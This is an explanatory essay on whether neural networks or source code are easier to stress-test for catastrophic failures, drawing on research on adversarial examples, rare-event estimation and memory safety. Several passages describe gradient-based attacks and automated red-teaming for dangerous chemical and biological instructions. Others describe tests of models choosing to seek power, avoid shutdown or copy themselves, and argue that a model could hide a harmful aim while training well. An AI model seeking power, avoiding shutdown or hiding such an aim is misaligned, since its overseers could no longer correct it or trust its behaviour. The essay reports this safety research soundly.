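# Are Learned Models or Hand-Written Software Easier to Stress-Test for Catastrophic Failures?

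## What is being compared and what a stress test can show

A stress test is a deliberate search for inputs or situations in which a system fails. Software engineers have been running stress tests for decades. Machine learning researchers started later, after finding that neural networks with excellent average scores could fail badly on particular inputs. They had to rebuild many of the methods because neural networks and ordinary programs work very differently inside. This difference matters most for rare, catastrophic failures, which a routine test will probably miss.

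### One task, two programs

An engineer can write a program by hand that makes a car brake for obstacles. Radar measures the distance to the nearest object ahead and the speed at which the gap is closing. The program divides distance by closing speed to get the seconds until impact, and brakes if the result is under two. With a gap of 20 metres and a closing speed of 15 metres per second, impact is 1.3 seconds away, so the car brakes. Anyone who reads code can inspect this rule and look for ways it could fail. For example, if the radar loses its signal and reports the distance as 9,999, a code for "no reading", the program computes about eleven minutes to impact at the same closing speed and does not brake. A careful reader can spot that fault before the car is driven.

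Engineers can also do the job with a learned model, a program whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted in training rather than hand-written instructions. They collect, say, a million camera images and label each one "brake" or "don't brake". They then build a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions that turns the brightness of the pixels into a single number between 0 and 1. The multipliers are called weights, and they start out random. A training program runs the network on a labelled image, measures the error, and calculates how a slight increase in each weight would change that error. The list of these sensitivities is called the gradient. The program then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many repetitions, the output is close to 1 for most images where a driver should brake, and the car brakes whenever the output exceeds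 0.5.

The finished file contains only weights. No line in it corresponds to "pedestrian" or to "two seconds", and although researchers have tools that recover some of the structure, nobody checks a network by reading it from top to bottom. The network can still contain faults. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an image classifier that correctly labels a photograph as a three-toed sloth with more than 99% confidence. With a little carefully calculated noise, too faint for a person to notice, the same classifier labels the picture a race car, again with more than 99% confidence. A braking network could have a fault of this kind for one particular pattern of glare on a wet road.

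A tester with white-box access can read and run a system's internals, not just see its outputs. These internals are the source code of the hand-written program and the weights of the network. With the weights, a tester can compute gradients for both the weights and the image's pixels. The pixel gradients show which tiny change to the image would move the output fastest in the wrong direction, which is one way to find pictures like the altered sloth.

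### What counts as a failure

A catastrophic failure is one so harmful that a single occurrence outweighs the benefit of long faultless operation. Most faults are only a nuisance, but failures this harmful justify an elaborate search. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car company that judges that one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. By that standard, if the chance of such an accident is above one in 100 million per mile, the car does more harm than good on average, however well it drives the rest of the time. Because the definition compares the harm of one failure with the benefit of normal operation, it applies just as well to a bank's payment system or a chatbot.

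A tester needs a standard for what counts as a failure. Kohli and colleagues define a bug as any behaviour inconsistent with a system's specification, which is an exact statement of what the system must or must not do. For the braking car, the specification might be that the car never touches an obstacle that was in view for two seconds or more. The tester also needs an oracle, which is whatever decides whether a test run ended in failure. In a simulator, the oracle can be very simple. Uesato and colleagues tested simulated cars and humanoids, and counted a failure when a car hit a wall or a humanoid's head dropped below 0.7 metres. Few real tasks have such a simple check. For a chatbot's medical advice, the oracle may have to be a doctor.

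Stress testing overlaps with red-teaming, in which testers play the part of an attacker. Kohli and colleagues make this comparison, but they also want to search for failures that arise without an attacker, such as the one caused by glare on the wet road. These failures can occur when a model performs badly in a situation unlike its training data.

### Finding a failure, measuring a rate, showing there is none

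Testing can aim at three results, which take very different amounts of effort. The easiest is to find a single failure, which proves that the system can fail and gives engineers something to repair. Estimating the failure rate is harder, and producing evidence that no failure exists is the hardest.

Uesato and colleagues quantified the difference between finding a failure and measuring a failure rate. They trained five controllers to drive a racing car round randomly generated tracks, and five more to keep a humanoid body standing from random starting poses. The median humanoid controller fell about once in 110,000 attempts, so finding a fall by testing random starting poses would have taken 77 hours on average.

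Uesato and colleagues then tried a guided search. A controller falls often while it is still learning, and the training records include the starting poses that led to falls. The researchers trained a second network on those records to predict the risk of a fall from the starting pose. They drew 10,000 random poses, ran the controller only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the controller fell. The median search took 33 attempts, or six minutes, after 70 minutes spent training the predictor. As they acknowledge, the method works only if the half-trained controller and the finished one fail in related ways.

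To estimate how often the humanoid falls to within a factor of three, with 95% reliability, the researchers needed 15,000 guided attempts, more than 400 times as many as they needed to find one fall. Random testing needed 510,000 attempts for the same estimate. For the racing car, finding a crash took 5 attempts, again in the median case, and estimating the crash rate took 750. Estimating a rate takes more attempts because it has to include every kind of failure in its proper proportion, while a search can stop at the first failure of any kind. The guided method deliberately runs risky starts more often than they would come up by chance, then gives each failure less weight to compensate. If it has neglected some kind of failure, the estimate will be wrong.

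Kohli and colleagues state that no amount of testing can formally guarantee that a system has no failures. There are usually far too many possible inputs to try them all. Formal verification can give this guarantee, using a computer-checked mathematical proof that the system meets its specification on every permitted input. Without a proof, a tester can only claim that, after a given number of trials with no failures, the failure rate is probably below a certain limit.

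### What a clean run is worth

The ceiling follows from a short calculation. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. It passes one trial with probability 1 − p and passes n in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If a given p would make a clean run of n trials less than 5% likely, a tester who has just seen such a run can reject that p at the usual 95% level of confidence. The largest p that survives is the one for which

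(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n.

A thousand clean trials therefore put the failure rate below about 3 in 1,000. The car company above needs a rate below one per 100 million miles, so n has to be 3 divided by 0.00000001, or 300 million miles without an at-fault accident. A clean run of 100 million miles is not enough, because a car with a failure rate exactly at the limit would complete it 37% of the time.

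*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applies the same calculation to the death rate on American roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, about twelve and a half years. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths. At the American rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving for the same hundred cars.

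Drug researchers call the 3/n formula the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. If 1,500 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the risk is probably below 1 in 500. This is an upper limit, not an estimate of the risk, because a drug that never causes the side effect and one that causes it once in a million patients would most likely give the same result. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also asks how thorough the methods for detecting the effect were. This matters equally for software, since almost any system will pass a test if the oracle overlooks failures.

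The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, that they come from the same mix of situations as real use, and that the system stays the same throughout. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list about system safety, objects that every software update potentially invalidates the miles driven before it, and so does every change in the surroundings. The robotaxi company Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, but that total spans many releases of software and hardware, and the company considers it still too small for a statistical verdict on deaths. Waymo approves each release separately, based on a written safety case that sets out tests and acceptance criteria. A correspondent in the same *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* thread points out that the formula assumes the best possible conditions, so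 a claim that fails even there is certainly overoptimistic. The correspondent would prefer to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence that engineers had already earned before the car went on the road.

The 3/n rule also applies only to random trials, which matters for nearly all stress testing because a tester who hunts for failures does not choose inputs at random. Ten thousand failed attempts by a skilled attacker may be much better evidence of safety than ten thousand random trials, or much worse if the attacker looked in the wrong place, and the rule cannot be used to distinguish these cases.

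### Three meanings of "easier"

People who call one kind of system easier to test than another may mean at least two things. One is that each failure takes less computing time, money or human labor to find. The humanoid controllers did very well on this measure once the researchers had their predictor. Another is that a search that finds nothing gives more confidence in the system. The two measures can favor different systems. A system that yields a new failure every few minutes does well on the first, but when the failures stop coming, the tester has good reason to doubt the search rather than trust the system.

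The remaining meaning of "easier" is that a lasting repair takes less work. In the hand-written braking program, an engineer can add a line that treats 9,999 as a missing reading, and can see which other lines use that value. To repair the network, engineers would gather images with the glare that caused the failure and train the network on them, which is called adversarial training when a search supplies the images. Training changes weights that the network also uses for every other image, so the engineers have to check that the glare problem is gone and that training has not caused a new one.

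### Weights and source code in the same product

Carmakers ship neural networks inside ordinary code, which reads the camera, scales the image, passes it to the network, compares the output with a threshold such as 0.5 and operates the brakes. A chatbot is also a model inside conventional software, which assembles the input text, filters the output and runs any tools the model calls. Some failures come from the interaction between the two. For example, if a new camera driver delivers the colours in a different order, the car may no longer brake for a red lorry, even though the code runs without an error and the network's weights haven't changed. Testing a real product therefore means testing the model, the conventional software and the interface between them.

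"Hand-written" software is also no longer necessarily typed by a person. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports Google's figure for April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving the results. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) gives figures from GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code. AI agents wrote the first draft of 17% of its pull requests (proposed changes to a body of code) in March 2026 and of more than 40% in September. Nobody has measured the share for the industry as a whole. For testing, the form of the software matters more than who wrote it, because people can read AI-generated source code, take it apart and run it piece by piece, just as they can with code a person typed. The comparison is therefore between weights and readable source code, regardless of who or what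 produced them.

Learned models may be easier to test because testers can run them millions of times unattended and use their gradients to search for failures. Source code may be easier because people can read it, split it into parts and sometimes prove things about it. Kohli and colleagues lean towards this second view, because they find that the established methods work well on traditional software but are extremely hard to apply to networks with hundreds of millions of weights and little visible structure. Sceptics argue that testing can certify neither, because catastrophic failures matter even at rates too low for any practical number of trials to reveal.

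## The case that learned models are easier to test

The fullest statement of this case comes from a dispute about whether people could lose control of advanced AI. Belrose (2023), who studied the internals of neural networks at the research group EleutherAI, opposed a moratorium on AI research in *AI pause will likely backfire*. Belrose argued that engineers make systems safe by repeatedly testing and correcting them, and that neural networks suit this process unusually well. Belrose then wrote a longer essay with Quintin Pope, *AI is easy to control*, in which they estimated the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%.

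Both essays compare AI systems with people and animals, whose brains nobody can copy, rewind or adjust one connection at a time. Much of what they list is equally true of source code, so it doesn't show whether learned models or hand-written software is easier to test.

### Read and write access

Belrose calls neural networks white boxes because engineers have "full read-write access to their internals". They can inspect every weight, record every intermediate value during a run, change any of these numbers and see what happens. Belrose argues that a network is "just a special type of computer program", which people can analyse and manipulate as they like at almost no cost.

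In the discussion of the essay, a critic objected that a trained model resembles a program with a billion unlabelled parameters and no documentation, so being able to inspect all of it is of little use to someone who doesn't know what to look for. Researchers who take networks apart spend months on small pieces of models that are already out of date. Belrose granted that analysis takes effort, but replied that running a gradient-based optimiser on a network takes almost none, and thought this was enough to support the argument.

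The critic then asked whether a software engineer would call a one-terabyte executable file a white box. An executable is the form of a program that a processor runs, usually without the names and comments that help people read it. Belrose answered that such a file would be much harder to reshape than a trillion weights, because an engineer can simply train the network further. That may be right, but they were comparing weights with the least readable form of software. Source code keeps its names, comments and division into parts. Retraining also helps mainly with repairing faults, which a tester has to find first.

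Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, suggests dropping the terms "white box" and "black box" and agreeing on two facts instead. Anyone with a language model's weights can view all of them and run gradient descent, the usual training procedure. But if the model reliably answers "apple" to some prompt, finding a satisfying explanation of why it didn't answer "banana" might take decades. For the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, Byrnes expects that the people who work on the code could explain most reliable behaviours quickly, often in minutes. Bugs that take years to understand exist but are rare. In a comment on the essay, Kaj Sotala called "decades" too pessimistic and guessed that researchers would have a fairly rigorous theory for such questions in less than a decade.

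A tester can find a failure without being able to explain it. If an image stops the car from braking, that is a failure even if nobody knows why the network responds to it that way. The explanation matters later, when engineers want to know how many other images share the fault. Byrnes's comparison with Linux is therefore a weak objection to the claim that failures in networks are easy to find, but a stronger one to any claim that a tester will know when the search is complete.

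### Copies, replay and control of the input

Pope and Belrose also argue that AI systems make ideal experimental subjects. In a passage that Byrnes quotes, they point out that researchers can run many experiments in simulated environments and reset the system's memory each time, which makes the experiments reproducible and prevents the system from adapting to the tester. Nobody could put a person through the hundreds of thousands of falls and near-falls that the simulated humanoids went through, then return that person to exactly the same state of mind.

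Ordinary programs are just as easy to copy, but they are sometimes harder to replay, because a large program's behaviour may depend on the clock, the contents of a database, messages from other machines, or which of two simultaneous tasks finishes first. A network on its own doesn't depend on these things, so the same weights, input and random numbers give the same output, apart from small rounding differences between machines. This is a modest advantage, and it shrinks once engineers put the network inside a product with a database and a clock.

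Byrnes objects that some AI systems learn while they work. If a system changes its weights whenever it does anything, earlier experiments tested a different system. Belrose replied, in the comments on Byrnes's essay, that testers can include this learning in the experiment by letting the system learn for a while in various environments and seeing what happens. But they would then have to test a different system for each possible history, and the 3/n rule would no longer apply. Byrnes accepts that current language models don't change their weights while answering, so his objection is strongest against systems that people may build later.

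The remaining premise in this group is that developers have full control over an AI system's "sensory environment", the text or images that reach it. Byrnes doubts that this control helps much, because a person lying in bed can work out something important about string theory, and a future AI system might do the same with no new input. Belrose answers that developers can still cut the system's reasoning short, return it to an earlier state or make it explain itself in ordinary language. Sam Marks, another commenter on Byrnes's essay, accepts that researchers have better access to networks than to people, and more control over the networks' inputs. But Marks worries about a very capable system that behaves well in the laboratory and is then deployed in the world, where its interactions, many of them with other AI systems, are hard to monitor.

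Controlling a learned model's input lets a tester deliver any test at will, which is more convenient than testing a program that reads files, sensors and network traffic all at once. But it doesn't reduce the number of tests a tester might need to run. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* adds that the freedom to experiment doesn't guarantee that testers can demonstrate every problem in advance, particularly if a system is capable enough to tell a simulation from the real world.

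### Following the gradient

Gradients are the one item on the list that ordinary source code mostly lacks. Backpropagation, which computes the gradient for the weights during training, can also compute the gradient for the input. This takes roughly as much computation as a few ordinary runs, however many inputs there are. Without it, a tester would have to change each input slightly and rerun the network each time, which means 10,000 extra runs for a 10,000-pixel image.

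A gradient search begins with a choice of loss, a number that rises as the output gets worse. Take the braking network and a photograph of a pedestrian, for which the output f(x) ought to be close to 1. The loss could be L(x) = 1 − f(x), which grows as the network moves towards "don't brake". Next the tester computes the gradient of this loss with respect to the pixels, written ∇L(x), and moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss. Finally comes a correction called projection. Suppose the tester allows no pixel to differ from the original by more than 0.01, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. Any pixel that has moved further goes back to that limit, and any that has left the scale goes back to 0 or 1. In symbols, one round of the search is

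x_new = Π( x + η × sign(∇L(x)) ),

where η is the size of the step, "sign" replaces each entry of the gradient by +1, −1 or 0, and Π stands for the projection. The tester repeats the round until the output drops below 0.5 or the budget runs out, and usually tries several starting points. Since the changes are too faint to turn the pedestrian into anything else, the right answer is still "brake", and nobody has to look at each new picture to judge it.

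A simplified network shows how much the gradient contributes. Let the score be a plain weighted sum of 10,000 inputs, in which every weight is either +0.02 or −0.02, and let the tester change each input by 0.01 up or down. The gradient of a weighted sum is just the list of weights. To lower the score, the tester lowers the inputs that have positive weights and raises those that have negative ones. Every change then contributes 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 in the same direction, and the total is

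10,000 × 0.0002 = 2.0.

If the tester picks the directions at random instead, about half the contributions are positive and half negative, and they nearly cancel. The typical size of what remains grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

√10,000 × 0.0002 = 0.02.

Suppose the car brakes when the score is above zero, and this photograph scores 1.5. The guided change lowers the score to −0.5, so the car doesn't brake. A random change of the same size would have to shift the score by 75 times the typical amount to cause the same failure. A tester who relied on random changes would never see it and would probably conclude that the network tolerates noise well. The gap widens with the size of the input. With a million input values, the guided change shifts the score 1,000 times as much as a typical random change of the same size.

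Unlike a weighted sum, a real network has slopes that change from place to place, so the search takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. There is usually some slope to follow. The hand-written braking rule has none in its final output. If the distance changes from 20 metres to 20.01, the decision is still "brake", and it changes only when the time to impact reaches two seconds. No gradual trend leads towards the faulty reading of 9,999 either. A software tester can construct a slope by measuring how close a run came to crossing a particular threshold, but has to do this separately for each condition. Engineers, by contrast, already choose a network's components so that gradients exist, because training depends on them.

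Belrose goes further and claims that gradient-based training is "almost impossible to trick". The argument is that if a network were secretly planning harm, the gradient would include the computation behind the plan, and further training would probably weaken that computation because it does nothing to improve the network's score. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* disagrees, arguing that a system with a harmful aim may understand that it needs to score well in training, and will then score as well as a harmless one. Gradient descent would improve its ability to score well without any pressure to change the aim. Testers face the same limit, because a gradient guides their search only towards failures that the loss describes, and it can mislead them even about those.

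### Why text is harder than images

Text can't be changed gradually the way a pixel's brightness can, because language models read it as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied small models with a list of 48,262 tokens, which allows about 10^468 possible texts of 100 tokens. A small step along the gradient from any of these texts ends at a point between tokens that doesn't correspond to any text.

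Wu and Hilton use the gradient to estimate roughly how replacing one token with another would affect the model's output. They represent each position in the text by 48,262 numbers, one for each possible token, with a 1 for the token that is there and 0 for all the others. The gradient with respect to these numbers estimates how much the model's score for a chosen output would rise if a different token were in that position. But a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and swapping tokens is a large change, so the estimate can be badly wrong. The tester has to run the model on the new text to check it.

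The search is also harder when the output depends on combinations of tokens. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that favours the chosen output only when the last two tokens are the same. No single token is good or bad by itself, so a method that gives each one an average score for its position provides no useful information. Their more elaborate method changes one token at a time and recomputes the gradient for the current text, so it can account for the neighbouring tokens. That helps, but the search becomes a series of informed guesses, and the factor of 100 from the worked example doesn't apply.

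### Learning from weaker versions

A tester can guide a search for failures without gradients from the system under test. In an early demonstration, Uesato and colleagues trained a second network on records of half-trained controllers to predict which starting conditions were dangerous. In the median case, random testing needed 198 times as many attempts as this search to find a crash in the driving simulator, and 3,100 times as many to find a fall in the humanoid simulator.

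The predictor had to be trained on half-trained controllers because the finished ones failed too rarely to provide enough examples. Training a humanoid controller took about 300,000 attempts. In the same number of random tests, the median controller would be expected to fall two or three times, with about a one-in-fifteen chance of not falling at all. Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler method, rerunning the starting poses that had led to falls in training. It needed about 10,000 attempts to find a fall in the median case, far fewer than random testing. However, one of the five humanoid controllers didn't fall from any of those poses, because it had learned to handle them in training, but it could still fall from others.

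Uesato and colleagues estimated failure rates using a weighting method called importance sampling. If a starting condition x has natural probability p(x) and the tester selects it with probability q(x), a failure there counts as p(x)/q(x) failures. The estimated rate is the sum of these weighted failures divided by the number of runs.

Suppose one start in 1,000 is icy, and the car crashes on 1% of icy starts and never otherwise. The true rate is one crash in 100,000 starts. If a tester makes half of all runs icy, ice comes up 500 times too often, so each crash counts as 1/500 of a crash. In 1,000 runs, 500 are icy and about five end in a crash. Five times 1/500 is 0.01, and dividing by 1,000 runs gives 0.00001, which matches the true rate. Random testing would take 100,000 runs, on average, to produce one crash.

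A poor predictor makes this estimate erratic but doesn't bias it, provided that every start keeps some chance of selection. If the predictor wrongly rates a dangerous start as safe, the tester will hardly ever run it, and the failure rate estimated from a limited test will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest running the guided and random tests side by side and trusting the random one if it turns up several failures, which at worst doubles the amount of testing.

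They also showed that random testing can leave an engineer unable to tell which of several systems is the most reliable. They tested 50 humanoid controllers from different stages of training. By the end of the random test, 36 of the 50 had never fallen, so the engineer could not choose among them. The guided test soon found falls in the weak ones and led to a choice that was more than three times as reliable.

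All this depends on late failures resembling early ones. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this assumption with a simple model in which the risk of failure is the difficulty of the situation multiplied by the weakness of the controller. If that were exactly true, the tester could use the half-trained controllers to rank situations correctly by risk without knowing how weak the finished controller is. The model doesn't hold for failures that only a competent system can have. For example, a beginner that crashes at the first bend never reaches the last straight, so testers can't learn from it what happens there at full speed.

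The method also doesn't fit Belrose's argument well, because it uses neither the controller's gradients nor its weights. The tester only has to choose the starting condition, observe the outcome and have records of related systems that fail more often. In principle, old releases of a hand-written program and their bug reports could serve the same purpose. Learned systems have an advantage because training produces a long series of weaker versions and a record of their failures as a by-product. Programmers, by contrast, usually fix the particular bugs they know about, so the bugs that remain in a mature program may have little in common with the reported ones.

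### Probabilities too small to sample

In recent work, Wu and Hilton applied similar ideas to language models, estimating how often a model's preferred next token would be a particular, very unlikely one. They used eight kinds of random text, such as strings of hexadecimal digits or English words, and chose tokens that the model ranked first between once in 100,000 and once in a billion times. To learn the true rates, they ran each model on 4.3 billion random texts. Each estimation method was then limited to the equivalent of 65,536 runs, and at that limit plain random testing would almost never produce the chosen token.

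One group of methods searched for texts that produced the token and used importance sampling to correct the count. These methods give no useful estimate if the search finds no such text. The other group used the model's internal states instead. Just before one of these models scores its possible next tokens, its state is a list of 512 numbers, called activations. Wu and Hilton recorded these states for a sample of texts, split each state into two uncorrelated parts, and combined every first part with every second part. From 65,536 recorded states, this can yield 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the tester counts how many of those would produce the rare token. The method treats the two parts as independent, although uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

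Both groups of methods beat random testing, and Wu and Hilton found that the search methods did better than the artificial states. But they had first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a tester in the field wouldn't know the true probabilities. Using the same models and texts without the adjustment, they found that the search methods often found no working text for the rarest tokens and so estimated the probability as zero, which is the worst kind of error for a safety test. The artificial states gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

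Parulekar and Liu's own method also works on the internal states, and it breaks one very rare event into a series of fairly common ones. A state's score is the margin by which the rare token beats its strongest competitor, which is negative for nearly all ordinary states. The program starts with a large population of states, discards those with the lowest scores, copies the survivors, and changes the copies at random while keeping their scores from falling below a cut-off. It then raises the cut-off and repeats until the cut-off reaches zero. The estimated probability is the product of the fractions that survived each stage. If half survived every time, thirty stages would reach an event with a probability of about one in a billion.

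This method needs a graded score to measure progress towards a failure before one occurs. Uesato and colleagues had ruled out comparable techniques for their controllers because the only outcomes were a fall or no fall. A language model provides a graded score on every run because it rates every possible token before choosing one. This may be a more general advantage of learned models than the gradient. The gradient that Parulekar and Liu use describes the statistical distribution they fitted to ordinary states. It keeps the copies realistic while the rising cut-off pushes them towards the rare token.

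The results depend on how heavily underestimates are penalized. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method beat the artificial states on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates carried a much heavier penalty, the artificial states did better because their errors were mostly overestimates. The new method's worst underestimates came from a poor match between the fitted distribution and the real one. The method also produces only a number, so engineers learn that the model can fail but get no example text to examine.

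These models have at most four layers, and a single unlikely token is very different from a harmful piece of advice. For longer answers, Parulekar and Liu point to another 2026 method, by Angell and colleagues, which estimates how often repeated sampling from one fixed prompt gives a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal states to make harmful answers much more common, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. The method directly uses the write access in Belrose's premise, since testers measure the original model by deliberately making a more harmful version of it.

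### Forecasting from near misses

Developers often test a model on a few thousand queries and then release it to users who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures at the larger scale from a test that had produced none. Most of them worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

A language model's answers are partly random, so a query that gets a safe answer today may get a dangerous one on the thousandth try. Jones and colleagues call the probability of a dangerous answer the query's elicitation probability. For a specific sentence, a tester can compute this probability by running the model once, without waiting for it to produce the sentence. The tester can then see how likely a dangerous answer was even when the model gave a safe one. A conventional program that passes a test usually doesn't show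 how close it came to failing.

Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of queries tends to grow in a regular way as the set gets larger. Write the probability as 10 to the power −k. Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, k shrinks by about the same ratio. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries works once in a million tries and the most dangerous of 1,000 works once in 10,000 tries. Then k has fallen from 6 to 4, or by a third. If the pattern holds, k will be about 2.7 for 10,000 queries and 1.8 for 100,000, which means that the most dangerous query will work about once in 460 tries and then once in 60. The actual method fits a straight line to the ten highest probabilities in the test, after a transformation that makes this pattern linear:

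log(1/n) = aψ + b, where ψ = −log(−log p).

Here p is the probability threshold that only one query in n exceeds, and a and b define the line. Statisticians use related methods to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

In one set of experiments, Jones and colleagues asked Claude models from 2024 for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances, and measured the chance that each query would produce one particular harmful answer. They used tests of 900 queries to forecast that chance for the most dangerous query among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries rather than the most dangerous few. A factor of ten is a wide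 margin by most standards, but the usual alternative is to report that the test found nothing.

The forecasts also covered total risk, which can be high even when each query looks fairly safe. If each of 10,000 queries has a one-in-10,000 chance of a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63%.

A second set of experiments involved no attacker. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions, like those that turn a model into a sales or medical assistant, and asked the model multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. When none of the instructions tested had made the bad option the more likely answer, they forecast the highest probability that option would reach with a larger set of instructions. The forecasts missed by 14 percentage points on average. Jones and colleagues acknowledge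 that choosing an option in a quiz isn't the same as acting on it.

The approach assumes that the queries after release resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues varied only the number of queries, not the kind, and their simulated attackers didn't adjust to the model's answers, as real ones do. They checked their forecasts on sets at most about a thousand times the size of the test, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would mean running a billion queries. They present forecasting as a complement to direct search, which has different weaknesses. Direct search can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice, and it can miss common ones if it varies the wrong part of the input.

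### Using AI models as testers

A Claude model wrote the queries for these experiments, 100,000 for each of 19 substances, after its developers had removed its usual tendency to refuse. Human testers could not have written that many in any reasonable time. This illustrates Belrose and Pope's point that models are easy to copy. A language model takes ordinary text as input, so another language model can question it continuously without special equipment.

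Automated testers cost money too, and Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to choose between them. They had a cheap model and a better one that cost 10 to 100 times as much per query, and wanted to find the most dangerous query they could on a fixed budget. After a small trial of each, choosing by forecast was right in 63% of cases, against 54% for always choosing the model that was more often right. In many cases the choice hardly mattered, because the two models would have done about equally well. When the results differed by a factor of more than 100, choosing by forecast was right 79% of the time. In one case the better model found more dangerous queries for any given number of tries, and its results also improved faster, but the cheap model still won with ten times as many tries.

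People still had to define what counted as a dangerous answer. To make the experiments feasible, Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one sentence for each substance, which misses every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, they let the model answer freely, up to 500 times per query, and counted an answer as dangerous if it contained a keyword. The forecasts were fairly accurate, correctly predicting in 75% of cases whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. However, checking for a keyword is a crude way to judge whether instructions would work, and generating more queries doesn't make it more accurate.

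## The case that hand-written software is easier to test

The case for hand-written software rests on the fact that programmers write source code for other programmers to understand, as well as for machines to run. Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, makes this case in *The zero-days are numbered* (April 2026). It argues that engineers build software like Firefox in modules so that people can reason about whether it is correct, which limits how obscure a fault can be. Firefox is complex "but not arbitrarily complex", so Mozilla considers its defects finite and expects engineers to be able to find them all.

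Mozilla made this argument about attacks on browsers, but it also applies to comparing software with neural networks, because any structure that people can follow in a network is only a side effect of training.

### Code that people can read and take apart

Source code often comes with names, comments and manuals that describe what it should do. In the braking program, a tester who read a comment explaining the radar's 9,999 code would go straight to the faulty division.

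Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a tool and code library for transferring data over networks, which runs in phones, cars and televisions. Stenberg (2026) describes how AI bug-finding tools use these second accounts. They detect when a comment doesn't match the code beneath it, compare the code with the published standards for internet protocols, and find wrong assumptions about other people's libraries. They can also check code for machines that the developers can't run tests on. An AI tester that questions a chatbot has nothing comparable to read before it chooses its questions.

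Dividing a program into modules can reduce the number of tests it needs. If a program has ten modules and each can be in 100 situations, testing them separately takes 1,000 tests, while testing every combination would take 10^20. Engineers can rely on the separate tests only if the modules affect one another in a few known ways, which they can test as well. In an ordinary neural network, a change to one early weight can alter almost every number computed after it, so a tester has no obvious way to divide the network into parts that can be tested separately.

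Real modules are less separate than this. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes a fault that survived in Firefox for 15 years because it appeared only when unusual conditions in distant parts of the browser coincided, so tests of each part alone would have missed it.

Modules can also contain the damage when a test misses something. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a separate process with little access to the rest of the computer, so an attacker usually has to combine several faults. In recent years, outside researchers had found several ways out of the sandbox that relied on the same weakness. Mozilla's engineers removed that weakness by changing the design instead of repairing each case. When they later used AI systems to search for escapes, the logs contained many attempts that failed because of this change, so it had also dealt with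 faults that nobody had yet found.

### Languages that rule out a kind of fault

The choice of programming language can remove some faults before testing begins. C and C++, the languages of most operating systems and browsers, let a program read or write almost anywhere in its own memory. A program with room for ten entries in a list may write an eleventh, overwriting whatever comes next in memory. It may also release a block of memory and keep using it after another part of the program has stored something else there. Attackers can sometimes use these errors to take control of a machine.

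In a memory-safe language such as Rust, the compiler, which translates source code into a form the processor can run, rejects much of this code. Other mistakes stop the running program before it can write outside the list. Testers therefore have far less reason to search for memory errors.

How much memory-safe languages help depends on the project. Google reported in November 2025 that memory errors had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20%, as programmers wrote more of the new code in these languages. Most of the 110 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 161 in November 2026 were memory errors, according to OpenNET's *Релиз Firefox 161* (2026). The share is much lower for curl, although it is a C program. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg counts 81 confirmed vulnerabilities in 2026 up to November and judges that a memory-safe language would probably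 have prevented 14 of them (17.3%).

Old code is the main obstacle. Mozilla helped develop Rust but says it can't stop everything else to rewrite decades of C++. AI is making these rewrites cheaper. Stenberg describes a project in which AI agents turned curl's 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust in a little over three weeks, at a stated cost of $8,600. During those weeks, curl's own developers fixed about 200 bugs, and the Rust version has none of those fixes.

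Memory-safe languages also allow exceptions to their safety rules. Code that controls hardware has to use raw memory addresses, which Rust permits in sections marked with the keyword "unsafe". Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, report a memory error in such a section of a program that keeps cloud customers separate on shared machines. Testers can at least find these sections by searching for the keyword.

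A compiler can enforce rules about memory because they concern the program's own operations, but it can't check a rule like "brake for pedestrians," which concerns the world outside the program. A braking program written in Rust would still divide 9,999 by the closing speed and fail to brake.

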